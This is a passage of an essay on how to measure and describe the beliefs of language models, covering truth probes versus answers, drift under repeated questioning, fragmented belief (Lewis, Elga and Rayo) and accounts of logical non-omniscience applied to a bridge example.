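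Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 is chance, and 4.54 is the highest value possible with 748 pairs. A negative d′ means that the scores are in the wrong order. A general lean towards "False" cannot cause this, because it lowers every score equally and leaves d′ unchanged.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after post-training |
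|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes separated true from false negations perfectly in every base model. The answers of OLMo 2 barely used this information. A d′ of 0.80 means that a true statement outscored a false one only about 71% of the time. In Apertus, at −0.88, it did so about 27% of the time. Both models also answered "False" to almost everything, so a researcher who looked only at the words would have seen the lean and missed the reversed order underneath. (The Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on "True" and "False" together, so their scores are less reliable.)

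A probe trained on plain statements had a d′ of −1.28 on the negated ones in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in Apertus, so it seems to have tracked whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". The answers may have followed the same signal, which would explain the errors, though Laubrock did not check this statement by statement. In the latent-belief notation, if z is the belief that Bokaro is in China, β should be negative for agreeing that Bokaro is not in China, but Apertus answered as if β were positive. Someone who saw only its answers would conclude that it had a single belief and misunderstood the question.

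Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, trains the models to imitate example dialogues, and it repaired most of this. Laubrock traced the repair by copying internal states from the fine-tuned model into the base model. At layer 16 of 32, copying only the states at the positions after the statement was enough to repair the base model's answers. In OLMo 2, however, copying the states of the statement itself at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. All the later layers still belonged to the base model, so they could evidently use a negated statement once the fine-tuned model had encoded it. The base OLMo 2 model's errors therefore came partly from how it represented the statement, and not only from how it read that representation out.

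Post-training doesn't always help. It lowered the d′ of the same models' answers by 0.34 on average when Laubrock had them judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, though probes could still tell the texts apart. The fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus included thousands of requests to judge statements true or false, but he found none about judging authorship. When he fine-tuned OLMo 2 with about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts among the training data, the d′ of its answers on new news texts rose to 4.28, compared with −0.30 without the labelled texts. On short chat messages it fell to −0.58, because AI-written chat can't be identified by the same features as AI-written news.

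When the Apertus base model answered wrongly about Bokaro, it may not have believed the right answer, even though a probe found it in the activations. A probe trained on labels can find information that the model never uses, which would not count as a belief. In the authorship task, simple word counts separated the texts as well as the probes did, so decoding something from activations is little proof of belief by itself. Steering along the truth direction moved the answers the right way after fine-tuning but had no clear effect in the base models. The cautious description is that the base models had the information and that fine-tuning made it something like a belief.

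### Repeating the question

Asking a question repeatedly can average out noise, but the result depends on whether the model can see its earlier answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had models generate a long sequence of answers to the same multiple-choice question. They tested the martingale property, which requires the model's expected next probability for an answer to equal its current one. A model's own answer adds no new evidence about the question, so it shouldn't shift the model's credence in a predictable direction.

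Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8. If this rises to 0.85 after it answers "yes" and falls to 0.6 after it answers "no", the expected value is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the property holds. If the values are instead 0.95 and 0.7, the expected value is 0.9, so the model drifts towards "yes" on average when its own answers are the only new input.

Kim and colleagues found drift of this kind early in the sequence. After enough answers, the probabilities settled and became coherent in this sense. Starting the sequence with seed answers made them settle sooner, and fine-tuning reduced the early drift without reducing accuracy. The settled value may differ from what the model believed at the start, because by then the model is predicting the continuation of a long list of its own answers. The probabilities of A and not-A might also settle at values that don't sum to 1.

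Separate sessions avoid this, but not all of the spread between their readings is measurement error. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then state a probability five times after each passage. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages. Likelihood reports and decisions also generally predicted one another better when they followed the same passage. Different sessions can therefore arrive at different beliefs, and the average of their readings may not match the belief in any one session.

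### A diagnostic sequence

For the bridge, a researcher could proceed in four steps.

1. **Repeat.** Ask about A and about not-A in fresh sessions. If 0.8 and 0.4 are the shares of "yes" in ten sessions each, the standard error of their sum is √(0.8 × 0.2/10 + 0.4 × 0.6/10) = 0.2, as large as the excess over 1, so the inconsistency may be chance. With 100 sessions each, the standard error is 0.06 and chance is an unlikely explanation. If the readings are token probabilities, repetition gives nearly the same numbers each time and proves nothing. A steady reading also isn't a strong belief: Dies and colleagues treat strength and stability as separate properties.

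2. **Paraphrase.** Put each question in several wordings. If the estimates of A from the two forms overlap, noise is enough to explain the gap. If each form is steady and the gap remains, ask the same questions about many other bridges. Contradictions that all run one way, such as affirming both statements, point to one belief on two scales. Contradictions that run both ways, with little disagreement between wordings of the same form, point to two sources of belief or to a readout that fails for some bridges.

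3. **Compare the probe with the answer.** Use a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements, at a layer where the model has already combined "not" with the rest of the sentence. If the probe is accurate and coherent on other bridges but the answers are not, suspect the readout. If the answers are coherent and the probe is not, suspect the probe. If both show the same conflict, a fault in one method of measurement is a less likely explanation.

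4. **Predict held-out behaviour.** Have the model make decisions that depend on the bridge's age, such as whether to include it in a tour of nineteenth-century bridges or which conservation rules to apply. Estimate z from the direct questions, and predict decisions that played no part in the estimate. If one z predicts them well, the model has one belief and the conflict is in the readings. If only the readings for A predict anything, the question about not-A is probably a bad measurement. If the readings for A predict some decisions and those for not-A predict others, the model has conflicting beliefs that operate in different situations. And if neither predicts anything, the researcher hasn't found a belief about the bridge at all.

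## Assigning conflicting beliefs to separate contexts

Suppose a researcher has ruled out noise and a faulty readout. The model's readings for A predict some of its decisions about the bridge, its readings for not-A predict others, and rewording the questions makes no difference. The researcher could then attribute two belief states to the model, each internally consistent and each guiding its decisions in different kinds of context. Philosophers call these states fragments, and they developed the idea to describe people.

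### Lewis's two maps of Princeton

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis described three inconsistent beliefs he had once held: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how Lewis would have behaved. Standing on Nassau Street, he would point across the street to show where north was. On the train, he would point along the track. To get from the street to the railway, he would set off at a right angle to the street.

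Egan objects that giving Lewis a single, inconsistent set of beliefs would explain less, though it might seem simpler. It is hard to say how someone would walk around a town they took to be geometrically impossible, but Lewis did nothing odd, because he followed one sensible map on the street and another on the train.

| Where Lewis is | Nassau Street runs | The railway runs |
|---|---|---|
| On Nassau Street | East–west | East–west |
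| On the train | North–south | North–south |

The belief that the street and the railway are parallel is always available because both maps show it. Neither map contains all three of the original beliefs. In Lewis's words, his beliefs appeared "now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

Stalnaker used the same device against logical omniscience. As Bjerring and Tang explain, he held that a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each showing itself in different situations. Each state is deductively closed, but a conclusion may need one premise from each. Suppose one state includes the belief that a certain bridge opened before 1900, and the other includes the belief that the law protects every bridge that opened before 1900. Then neither state has to include the belief that the law protects that bridge.

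Dividing beliefs into fragments can't by itself explain ignorance of logical truths, because they are true in every possible world and so belong to every fragment. Stalnaker said that people who seem ignorant of a logical truth lack information about words, namely that a certain complicated sentence expresses a truth. But anyone who knew that the axioms of a logical system were true sentences, and that its rules led only from true sentences to true sentences, would also know that every theorem was a true sentence. Stalnaker therefore needed division as well, with the information about words divided among fragments.

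### Elga and Rayo's access tables

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turned this picture into a theory of credence and choice. In their opening example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. The answer is on a note within Watson's reach. Watson should obviously look at the note, but standard decision theory implies that looking is pointless, because the answer is a logical truth and a coherent Watson would already be certain of it.

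Dropping the laws of probability would allow Watson to look, but it would also allow him to think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny". A natural compromise is to require him to respect only obvious entailments. Elga and Rayo show that no single set of credences can do this. Take a proof in which each line obviously entails the next, and write q for Watson's credences. If he respects every step, then

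q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

It follows that q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), so he also respects the entailment from the first line to the last, however hard that entailment is to see.

One solution gives a thinker several sets of credences, listed in an *access table*. Each row pairs a choice condition, a type of situation where the thinker has to act or answer, with a coherent probability function. In each condition, the thinker should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to that condition's row.

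The probabilities in each row are coherent over possible worlds, but these include worlds where people use words such as "and" and "not" differently. A row can therefore give some probability to a contradictory sentence's being true. To keep thinkers minimally competent, Elga and Rayo require local coherence. If the thinker is attending to sentences A and B, which makes them *salient*, then the row must satisfy these rules:

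P(not-A) = 1 − P(A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

A thinker learns more logic by attending to more sentences. Each time new sentences become salient, the obvious logical facts about them become available, and every row of the table updates on those facts. For example, Moriarty offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

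((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

At first Watson attends only to the whole sentence and thinks it may well be true. He then attends to its parts and works out that "(S and not-W) or S" is true exactly when S is. Next he finds that the rest of the sentence is true only when W is true and S is false. The whole sentence is therefore a contradiction, so it now has probability 0 in every row, and he declines the bet.

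Choosing what to attend to next follows the same rule of expected utility. Suppose Watson starts with a credence of 0.1 in the sentence. Taking the bet at once is worth 0.1 × £95 − 0.9 × £5 = £5 on average. If he expects thinking to settle the question, he can bet only if the sentence turns out to be true, which is worth 0.1 × £95 = £9.50. Thinking is therefore worth up to £4.50 of effort. (Deciding whether to think also takes effort, as does deciding whether to make that decision, and Elga and Rayo leave this regress for further work.)

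A language model's written reasoning plausibly serves the same function as Watson's attention, since each line gives the model new sentences to work from. However, the rule that every row updates can hold only within a conversation, because what a model works out in one conversation is missing from the next unless someone copies it over. Egan also doubts the rule for people, because if every fragment took in all new evidence, the fragments would gradually become alike.

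### One form of question right, another wrong

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes a man called Jack who rarely sees his neighbour, Beatrice Ogden. When someone asks how he knows her, he immediately answers that she lives in apartment 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If we say simply that Jack believes Ogden lives in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither. Elga and Rayo compare his memory to a phone book sorted by name, which has the same listings as one sorted by number but is of little use to someone who has only the number.

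An access table can describe a language model with the reversal curse in the same way. Suppose a model correctly answers "Smith" when asked who designed a bridge, but names a different bridge when asked what Smith designed.

| Choice condition | Probability that Smith designed the bridge |
|---|---|
| The question names the bridge and asks for the architect | 0.95 |
| The question names Smith and asks for a bridge | 0.05 |

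Each row is coherent, and each answer is reasonable given the probabilities in its row, but it isn't obvious what the model believes. If a high probability in one row were enough for belief, the model would believe both that Smith designed the bridge and that he didn't, since the second row gives the negation 0.95, while if every row had to be high, it would believe neither. Elga and Rayo instead use the whole table, attributing a set of beliefs when those beliefs predict behaviour similar enough to what the table predicts.

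A low probability in one row may mean only that the information didn't come to mind. Bjerring and Tang consider someone who can't think of "dreamt" when a crossword asks for a word ending in "mt". This person isn't confident that there is no such word, but the row has to contain a number. In the bridge example, a researcher could ask the model directly whether Smith designed the bridge. If it answers yes, the 0.05 reflects a failure to recall, but if it answers no, the conflict is more serious.

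Access tables don't show how a thinker stores information. The model might have one record that it can search in only one direction, or it might have separate forward and reverse entries, as Coda-Forno and colleagues' results suggest. Elga and Rayo see this as an advantage, because two very different minds can then have the same information available for the same purpose. It is less helpful to someone trying to correct the model, who needs to know whether changing one answer will also change the other.

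A choice condition may need to specify a task as well as a situation. Egan describes a chess player who plays shrewdly but sincerely gives others terrible advice. Similarly, one of Slocum and colleagues' models used an implanted false law of gravity to solve physics problems but marked the law as false when checking a text for mistakes.

### When a division explains something

If every question gets its own row, no readings can conflict. In the bridge example, even two groups are enough. Of the seven ways to divide the four readings into two groups, three make both groups coherent.

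| One group | The other group |
|---|---|
| A | not-A, B, "A and B" |
| A, B | not-A, "A and B" |
| A, "A and B" | not-A, B |

The readings alone give no reason to prefer one of these divisions or to think any of them is real. Elga and Rayo recognise this problem and want choice conditions fine enough to account for most of what a thinker does, but coarse enough that the table isn't just a list of the thinker's responses. Egan adds that there should be some possible pattern of behaviour that would count against attributing any beliefs at all.

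New readings can provide independent evidence. Suppose the 0.8 for A came from a prompt in the style of a travel guide, and the other three readings came from prompts in the style of an engineering survey. The researcher could then take all four readings in both styles and might get these results:

| Statement | Travel guide | Engineering survey |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| not-A | 0.20 | 0.40 |
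| B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A and B | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Each column is coherent and the two columns disagree about A, which supports a division into two fragments. The original inconsistency arose because the researcher took one reading from the first column and three from the second. If both columns had contained the original four numbers, dividing the readings by style would not have explained the inconsistency.

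The researcher should also be able to predict which fragment will guide the model's response, by deciding in advance which column applies to a new kind of prompt, such as a tourist's question about weight limits, and using it to predict the model's answers and decisions. These predictions should be more accurate than those based on a single belief that each prompt measures on its own scale. Smolin and Wilder made a similar comparison for likelihood reports and bets and found that a second hidden number added almost nothing, so their results give no reason to put those two kinds of response in separate fragments.

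In *Against fragmentation*, Norby doubts that fragments explain anything. According to the theory, people who believe P act as if P is true when the fragment containing P is active. But a fragment is active just when it guides behaviour, so this means only that people act as if P is true when they are disposed to do so. Psychologists can discover which cues bring a particular belief to mind, but Norby argues that those cues would then be enough to predict behaviour without fragments. Fragments also don't match known divisions in memory. A picture of an octopus can remind someone of facts about octopuses but not of facts about spiders, although a single memory system handles both.

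The two styles of prompt suggest a reply. Finding that a prompt gives 0.8 for A helps predict what the model will say about other bridges if beliefs switch in groups, but not if each belief has its own cues. The claim that beliefs switch in groups could be false, so it isn't trivial. Norby's evidence about memory is a good reason to test it, because human beliefs often seem to come to mind one at a time.

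### Omniscience within a fragment

Bjerring and Tang argue that dividing a thinker's beliefs into fragments still credits the thinker with too much knowledge. Suppose a fragment contains some premises and the rules needed to derive C from them. The premises and rules hold in every world the fragment leaves open, so every line of the derivation, including C, is true in those worlds too. The thinker therefore knows C in that fragment, even if the derivation takes a thousand lines. Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to produce conclusions that no ordinary person would recognise.

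Defenders of fragmentation could divide the premises and rules among so many fragments that no fragment contains enough to derive much. Bjerring and Tang reply that even trivial inferences would then not be guaranteed. Someone could know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, without concluding that it has many fountains. Elga and Rayo introduced local coherence to preserve the ability to make such inferences.

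Another possible reply is that a thinker may know a rule in general but fail to see that it applies in a particular case, as often happens to students faced with a complicated formula. But Bjerring and Tang stipulate that the thinker understands the premises, which makes it hard to explain why they would fail to see that the rule applies.

Elga and Rayo can also appeal to salience. If S₁ and S₂ are salient, local coherence constrains "S₁ and S₂", but it doesn't constrain "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)" until "S₁ and S₂" is salient too. The thinker's competence therefore extends only one step beyond what they are attending to. Bjerring and Tang find it puzzling that a slightly longer sentence wouldn't be salient when all its parts are. They add that first-year logic students know the rules in full generality, and that a theory shouldn't imply otherwise.

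A referee suggested to Bjerring and Tang that knowing a rule might be a habit of inferring correctly in most cases. Since a habit can fail at any step, someone could know a rule in this sense without knowing everything that follows from it. Bjerring and Tang doubt that this would save Elga and Rayo's theory, and note that people can know the general fact as well as have the habit.

Treating inference as a habit seems to describe language models more realistically, but it makes fragments less important, because the limit is now on inference. A model can state a rule correctly, have all the premises in its prompt and still miss the conclusion. Dividing its beliefs by context doesn't explain this, because one context contains everything it needs. Beliefs can also be incoherent within a single context. In one of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proofs, GPT-5.2 derived P from "Q or P", with both sentences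 in the text, yet it rejected the same step when asked about it separately. To explain this with fragments, one would have to say that the model loses access to the meaning of "or" while writing proofs. Fragments explain conflicting beliefs and failures of retrieval better than they explain failures of inference.

### Lai on the preface paradox

In *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, Lai (2025) argues that the author in the preface paradox doesn't have inconsistent beliefs. The requirement to be consistent applies to her only if all her beliefs form a single system. But if they do, she has perfect access to every claim in the book and to its justification, so she has no good reason to say that the book contains a mistake. Lai compares this to a book with only two claims. An author who vividly recalls both claims and the reasons for them would have no good reason to say in the preface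 that one of them is wrong.

Neither half of the argument is convincing. If the requirement doesn't apply to Anna, she may not be at fault, but her claims and her preface still can't all be true. Perfect memory doesn't make her evidence infallible. If she is 99% sure of each of 200 independent claims, at least one is probably wrong. With only two such claims, the chance of a mistake is about 2%, which explains why the preface looks absurd in the short book. Lai replies that taking remote possibilities of error into account would leave us unable to justify everyday beliefs, but being 99% sure of a claim is hardly scepticism about it.

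A language model could provide a test. A researcher could put all 200 claims and the evidence for them in one prompt, and then ask whether any claim is likely to be false. If the model had admitted to a mistake only because its beliefs were in separate contexts, it should now withdraw the admission. If the admission came from ordinary uncertainty, it should remain. (A model trained to sound modest might also keep it, so the researcher should compare long lists with short ones.)

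A divided mind isn't always a fault. Egan argues that someone who forms certain beliefs unreliably may do better to keep them in a separate fragment, where they misguide fewer of that person's actions.

### How earlier text changes a reading

The text before a statement can change a truth probe's reading of it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied this in two sizes of Llama 2 and in OLMo 7B with and without training to follow instructions. They probed hypotheses such as "The children are wet", with and without a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water". When they included the premise, they labelled it in the prompt as correct or incorrect. In other versions, they replaced it with an unrelated sentence or random characters.

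A model might accept what the prompt says about the premise or rely on its own belief about it. Suppose a probe scores the hypothesis 0.5 alone and 0.8 when the prompt calls the premise correct. When the prompt calls the premise incorrect, the score should be 0.5 or lower if the model accepts what the prompt says, but should stay at 0.8 if the model relies on its own belief. Schouten and colleagues measured how far probes departed from each pattern. No probe that responds to the premise can match both perfectly.

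The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but their readings often changed with text that should have made no difference. The types of error depended on the layer, the model and the data. Schouten and colleagues also shifted the model's representation of the premise along the truth direction to see whether the reading of the hypothesis also shifted. The results suggest that such directions help carry information from premises to conclusions.

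A difference between a probe's readings in two contexts is weak evidence of separate belief fragments unless it is larger than the change caused by irrelevant text. Before comparing readings from a travel guide and an engineering survey, a researcher could measure how much the readings change after an unrelated paragraph, such as one about cheese. The probe must also work in both contexts, because truth directions can change with the prompt template, as Poulis and colleagues found.

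Schouten and colleagues' models are now old and small. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether models' beliefs stay consistent as the context gets longer. This matters to anyone who treats a model's growing text as a record of its reasoning. Questions with one right answer are a poor test because they mix consistency with ability, since a model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake. Tsujimura and colleagues therefore designed multiple-choice questions in which any option the model chose was correct.

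Greater size alone did not make models more consistent, but further pre-training on code and mathematics did, even though the models with this training made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and superficial consistency don't necessarily go together. A researcher who only counts contradictions in a transcript could therefore misjudge how stable the model's beliefs are.

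### Changed beliefs and suppositions

Norby also objects that fragment theories can't distinguish belief from acceptance, Stalnaker's term for treating something as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. For example, someone says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." The listener knows that the tooth isn't gold but goes along with the description to keep the conversation moving. In this context the listener acts as if the tooth were gold, which is all that fragment theories require for belief. The same problem arises when people suppose something for the sake of argument or play a part.

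A researcher can tell these cases apart by changing the purpose of the conversation and asking again. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.8 that the bridge opened before 1900, and then sees one of three texts.

| Earlier text | Reading of A during the task | Reading of A for a real decision afterwards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An archive record says the bridge opened in 1950 | 0.1 | 0.1 | New evidence changed the belief |
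| Instructions for an engineering survey, with no dates | 0.6 | 0.6 while the survey continues, 0.8 after it | The survey brings a different fragment into use |
| A short story in which the bridge opened in 1950 | 0 | 0.8 | The model was only supposing that it opened in 1950 |

The real decision might be whether to apply for a permit that only bridges built before 1900 need. In the story, the model reasons as if the bridge dates from 1950, as a novelist would, but its belief about the actual bridge doesn't change. Reading 0 inside the story and 0.8 outside it is therefore not inconsistent. The survey is different because the model gives 0.6 even when a real decision depends on the answer.

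This gives fragment theorists a reply to Norby. He allows that further conditions might separate belief from acceptance, but objects that conditions on a state's causes wouldn't capture the difference in how the two guide behaviour. The permit decision tests that difference. Schouten and colleagues' comparison can't test it alone, because a model that believes the prompt and a model that is playing along will both accept what the prompt says about the premise. The researcher also has to ask about the premise outside the task.

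Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts by prompt, but the model often dropped them when told to reason from first principles. Those facts therefore fit the last row of the table better than the first.

### Which entity holds the belief

Fragments are parts of a single believer, but it isn't obvious what the believer is for a language model. It might be the model itself, an individual conversation, or a persona (a character the model plays). Chalmers discusses this question, as do Beckmann and Butlin (2026), and the answer affects what counts as an inconsistency.

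| Believer | A in one conversation, not-A in another |
|---|---|
| The model | One believer has conflicting beliefs |
| Each conversation | Two believers disagree |
| A persona | A conflict if the same persona gives both answers, a disagreement if two personas do |

The strongest reason to treat the model as the believer, rather than each conversation, is that all its conversations use the same weights. When Slocum and colleagues trained a false fact into a model, the fact appeared in separate conversations on many subjects. Other results fit better with treating each conversation as a believer. Filbry and colleagues found far fewer violations of the laws of probability within one conversation than between conversations. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's reports and decisions usually matched better when both came after the same passage of reasoning.

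It is harder to judge whether a persona has its own beliefs. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may give steady, coherent answers that it contradicts as soon as the role ends. If the role affects only what the model says, the theory looks like a supposition. If the model also acts on the theory in real tasks, such as booking travel or editing a database, there is more reason to attribute the belief to the persona.

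Egan raises a similar question about people. If someone's beliefs were divided sharply enough, we might say that one agent controlled the body by day and another by night, but he sees no easy way to decide how sharp the division must be before there are two agents. Researchers can measure a language model's beliefs without settling this, as long as they specify which believer they are scoring. For example, someone deciding whether to use the model as a guide for next year's visitors to the bridge needs to know how its answers vary across conversations, while a visitor already talking to it needs to know what it will keep saying in that conversation.

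## Describing beliefs that stop short of their logical consequences

A model can have every premise in one context and still miss the conclusion, so dividing its beliefs into fragments doesn't explain every gap. The alternative is to attribute a single belief state that is not deductively closed, meaning that it doesn't include everything that follows from it. Suppose a model affirms that a bridge opened before 1900, and that if it did, it carries trains. When asked whether the bridge carries trains, the model may still have no view.

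Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, calls a thinker incomplete if they fail to endorse a consequence of what they endorse, and incoherent if they deny one. Parikh thinks it is fortunate that most people are both, because someone with contradictory beliefs who also drew every consequence would believe everything. For example, people who believe that all men are equal, that Gandhi and Hitler were men, and that the two were not equal don't conclude that pigs fly.

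A good account of a model's beliefs has to allow that the model may not believe everything its beliefs imply, while still treating it as able to reason. Most accounts do one of these better than the other.

### Explicit and implicit belief

In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque distinguished explicit beliefs, which a thinker actively holds, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows logically from the explicit ones. Implicit beliefs are deductively closed, but explicit beliefs are not, because Levesque defined them using *situations* instead of possible worlds. A situation can make a sentence true, false, both, or neither. A thinker explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every situation that the thinker has not ruled out.

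Levesque read "if A then B" as "not-A or B". In a situation where A is both true and false and B is not true, "not-A or B" is still true because not-A is true. A model that leaves this situation open can therefore explicitly believe A and "if A then B" without explicitly believing B. It still implicitly believes B, since A cannot be both true and false in any possible world.

The drawback is that a missing belief in B always comes with confusion about A. In every situation compatible with the model's beliefs, A is true, and so is either not-A or B. The model must therefore explicitly believe "B, or both A and not-A", which is an odd belief to attribute to a model that merely failed to consider trains.

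Explicit beliefs are also closed under a weaker logic. Anyone who believes A and B separately must believe "A and B", so the account can't describe a model that affirms both but misses the conjunction. Anyone who believes A must also believe "A or C" for every C. For example, anyone who believes the bridge opened before 1900 must believe that it opened before 1900 or the moon is made of cheese. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* offers a way to avoid this last result by giving each sentence a topic as well as truth conditions. Someone can then know A without knowing "A or C" if C introduces a new topic. But "if A then B" already includes B's topic, so a difference in topic can't explain why a model that believes A and "if A then B" misses B.

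### Awareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's 1987 approach kept possible worlds for implicit belief and added a list of the sentences that a thinker is aware of. An explicit belief is an implicit belief that is on the list. The model believes implicitly, but not explicitly, that the bridge carries trains, because that sentence is not on its list.

However, anyone who is aware of "if A then B" is presumably aware of B, which is part of it. If the list includes the parts of every sentence on it, then a thinker who explicitly believes A and "if A then B" also explicitly believes B. For the thinker to fail to explicitly believe B, "aware" has to mean something closer to "has worked out". Fagin and Halpern's logic permits this because the list may contain any sentences, but then the list only records which beliefs are missing.

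Parikh makes a similar objection using Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it is true, and lack of awareness can't be the reason, because people are aware of the conjecture. He also doubts that computational complexity helps, because it measures the difficulty of an infinite family of questions, not of a single one. If the conjecture is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom and proves it in one line. More broadly, he objects that these methods adjust a logic that implies omniscience without first settling how to measure what a thinker believes. Researchers who study language models do have measurements, but an awareness list built from those measurements can't explain them.

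### Impossible worlds

In a paper first published in 1975, Hintikka proposed keeping the definition of belief but adding impossible worlds, which are descriptions of how things might be that break the laws of logic. A thinker still believes whatever is true in every world they haven't ruled out, but these may now include a world where A and "if A then B" are true and B is not. This world couldn't exist, but including it represents the fact that the thinker hasn't noticed the problem with it.

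Impossible worlds also allow a single distribution to produce the four incoherent readings about the bridge.

| A | not-A | B | A and B | Weight | Kind of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | True | 0.3 | Possible |
| True | False | False | False | 0.3 | Possible |
| False | True | True | False | 0.2 | Possible |
| True | True | True | False | 0.2 | Impossible |

Adding the weights of the rows where each statement is true gives 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, as required. The impossible worlds must have a total weight of at least 0.2, because the readings for A and not-A sum to 1.2, and each possible world adds its weight to this sum once, while an impossible world adds its weight at most twice.

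This flexibility is also a problem, because a theory that admits every impossible world can reproduce any readings, so no readings can conflict with it. To reproduce a given set, we can list the statements from the highest reading to the lowest, then use a world where none of them is true, one where only the first is true, one where only the first two are true, and so on. The differences between successive readings determine the weights of these worlds. Dogramaci argues in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* that the laws of probability become vacuous in this way if we apply them to whatever worlds a thinker takes to be possible and no longer require certainty in every logical truth.

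Closure returns under the natural remedy, which is to exclude worlds that are obviously impossible, such as one where A and "if A then B" are true and B is not. A world closed under every one-step inference is also closed under every longer proof, by the same chain argument that Elga and Rayo used for credences. Bjerring and Tang point out that this doesn't depend on how we define "obvious".

The philosopher Mark Jago responded to this dilemma in 2014. He accepts that rational thinkers miss some trivial consequences of what they know, but argues that it is always indeterminate exactly where. The borderline is vague, like the borderline between a heap of sand and a few grains. (*Impossible Worlds*, his 2019 book with Francesco Berto, sets out the wider theory.)

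Researchers can look for the missing step in a language model's beliefs by asking it about each line of a proof in a separate session. If the last line the model affirms changes when the questions are reworded but keep their meaning, the results fit Jago's view. But a model that always stops at the same trivial line has a determinate gap, which on Jago's view a rational thinker doesn't have.

### Belief indexed by reasoning steps

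The accounts so far describe what a thinker believes at one moment, but competence partly depends on what the thinker can do next. In *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, Rasmussen (2015) considers reasoners with limited resources. Rasmussen argues that we can't expect the knowledge of such a reasoner to obey any closure principle except the trivial one that whoever knows P knows P. But we can still expect the reasoner to make some inferences, such as concluding "it is cold" from "it is snowing" and "it is cold whenever it snows".

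In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper use impossible worlds to represent both what a thinker believes now and what it can come to believe through a given number of reasoning steps, where each step applies one rule of inference. For example, a model that believes A and "if A then B" but not B can come to believe B in one step. The conclusion of a thousand-line proof might take a thousand steps, more than the model has time for.

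This avoids the dilemma because each inference now takes effort. A competent thinker can make any single inference but may not have made it yet, so competence no longer implies logical omniscience.

One problem with this account is that the number of steps depends on the list of rules, so a proof that takes ten steps with one list may take three with another. Another is that the account describes where some correct sequence of steps would lead, and a thinker may not find that sequence. Language models also take incorrect steps, as their faulty proofs showed.

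The accounts differ further if the model denies B, meaning that it believes not-B, instead of having no view.

| Account | No view on B | Denial of B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Levesque's situations | Allowed if the model leaves open that A is both true and false | Allowed, but the model must believe that A or B is both true and false |
| Awareness | Allowed if B is not on the list | Not allowed |
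| Every impossible world | Allowed | Allowed |
| Impossible worlds, minus the obviously impossible | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Reasoning steps | Allowed before the model takes the step | Allowed before the step, which leads to an open contradiction |

The awareness row assumes that at least one possible world fits the model's implicit beliefs. Of these accounts, indexing by steps seems to best fit a model that misses B when it answers immediately but reaches B after reasoning. It fits less well if the model still denies B after taking the step.

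### Being unsure of logical facts

The same problem arises for credences. *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* extends Skipper and Bjerring's approach to them, so that the laws of probability constrain a thinker's credences only in light of what the thinker can infer with limited resources.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true in every possible world, so "1 + 1 = 2" entails it, and a coherent thinker must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone less sure is open to a Dutch book. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) notes, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, that the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the thinker doesn't. Losing such a bet is therefore evidence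 of ignorance, but not necessarily of bad reasoning.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement. If P entails Q, a thinker's credence in Q must be at least as high as their credence in P, but only once they know about the entailment. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to A, 0.95 to "if A then B" and 0.5 to B. Adams's rule requires at least 0.85 for B. On Hacking's proposal, a researcher should first ask the model whether the argument from A and "if A then B" to B is valid. If the model answers yes, the 0.5 violates the requirement. Since current models readily recognise simple arguments as valid when asked, the proposal allows few gaps of this kind. It allows more when the connection between the statements requires a long proof. It doesn't specify what the credences should be before the thinker learns of the connection.

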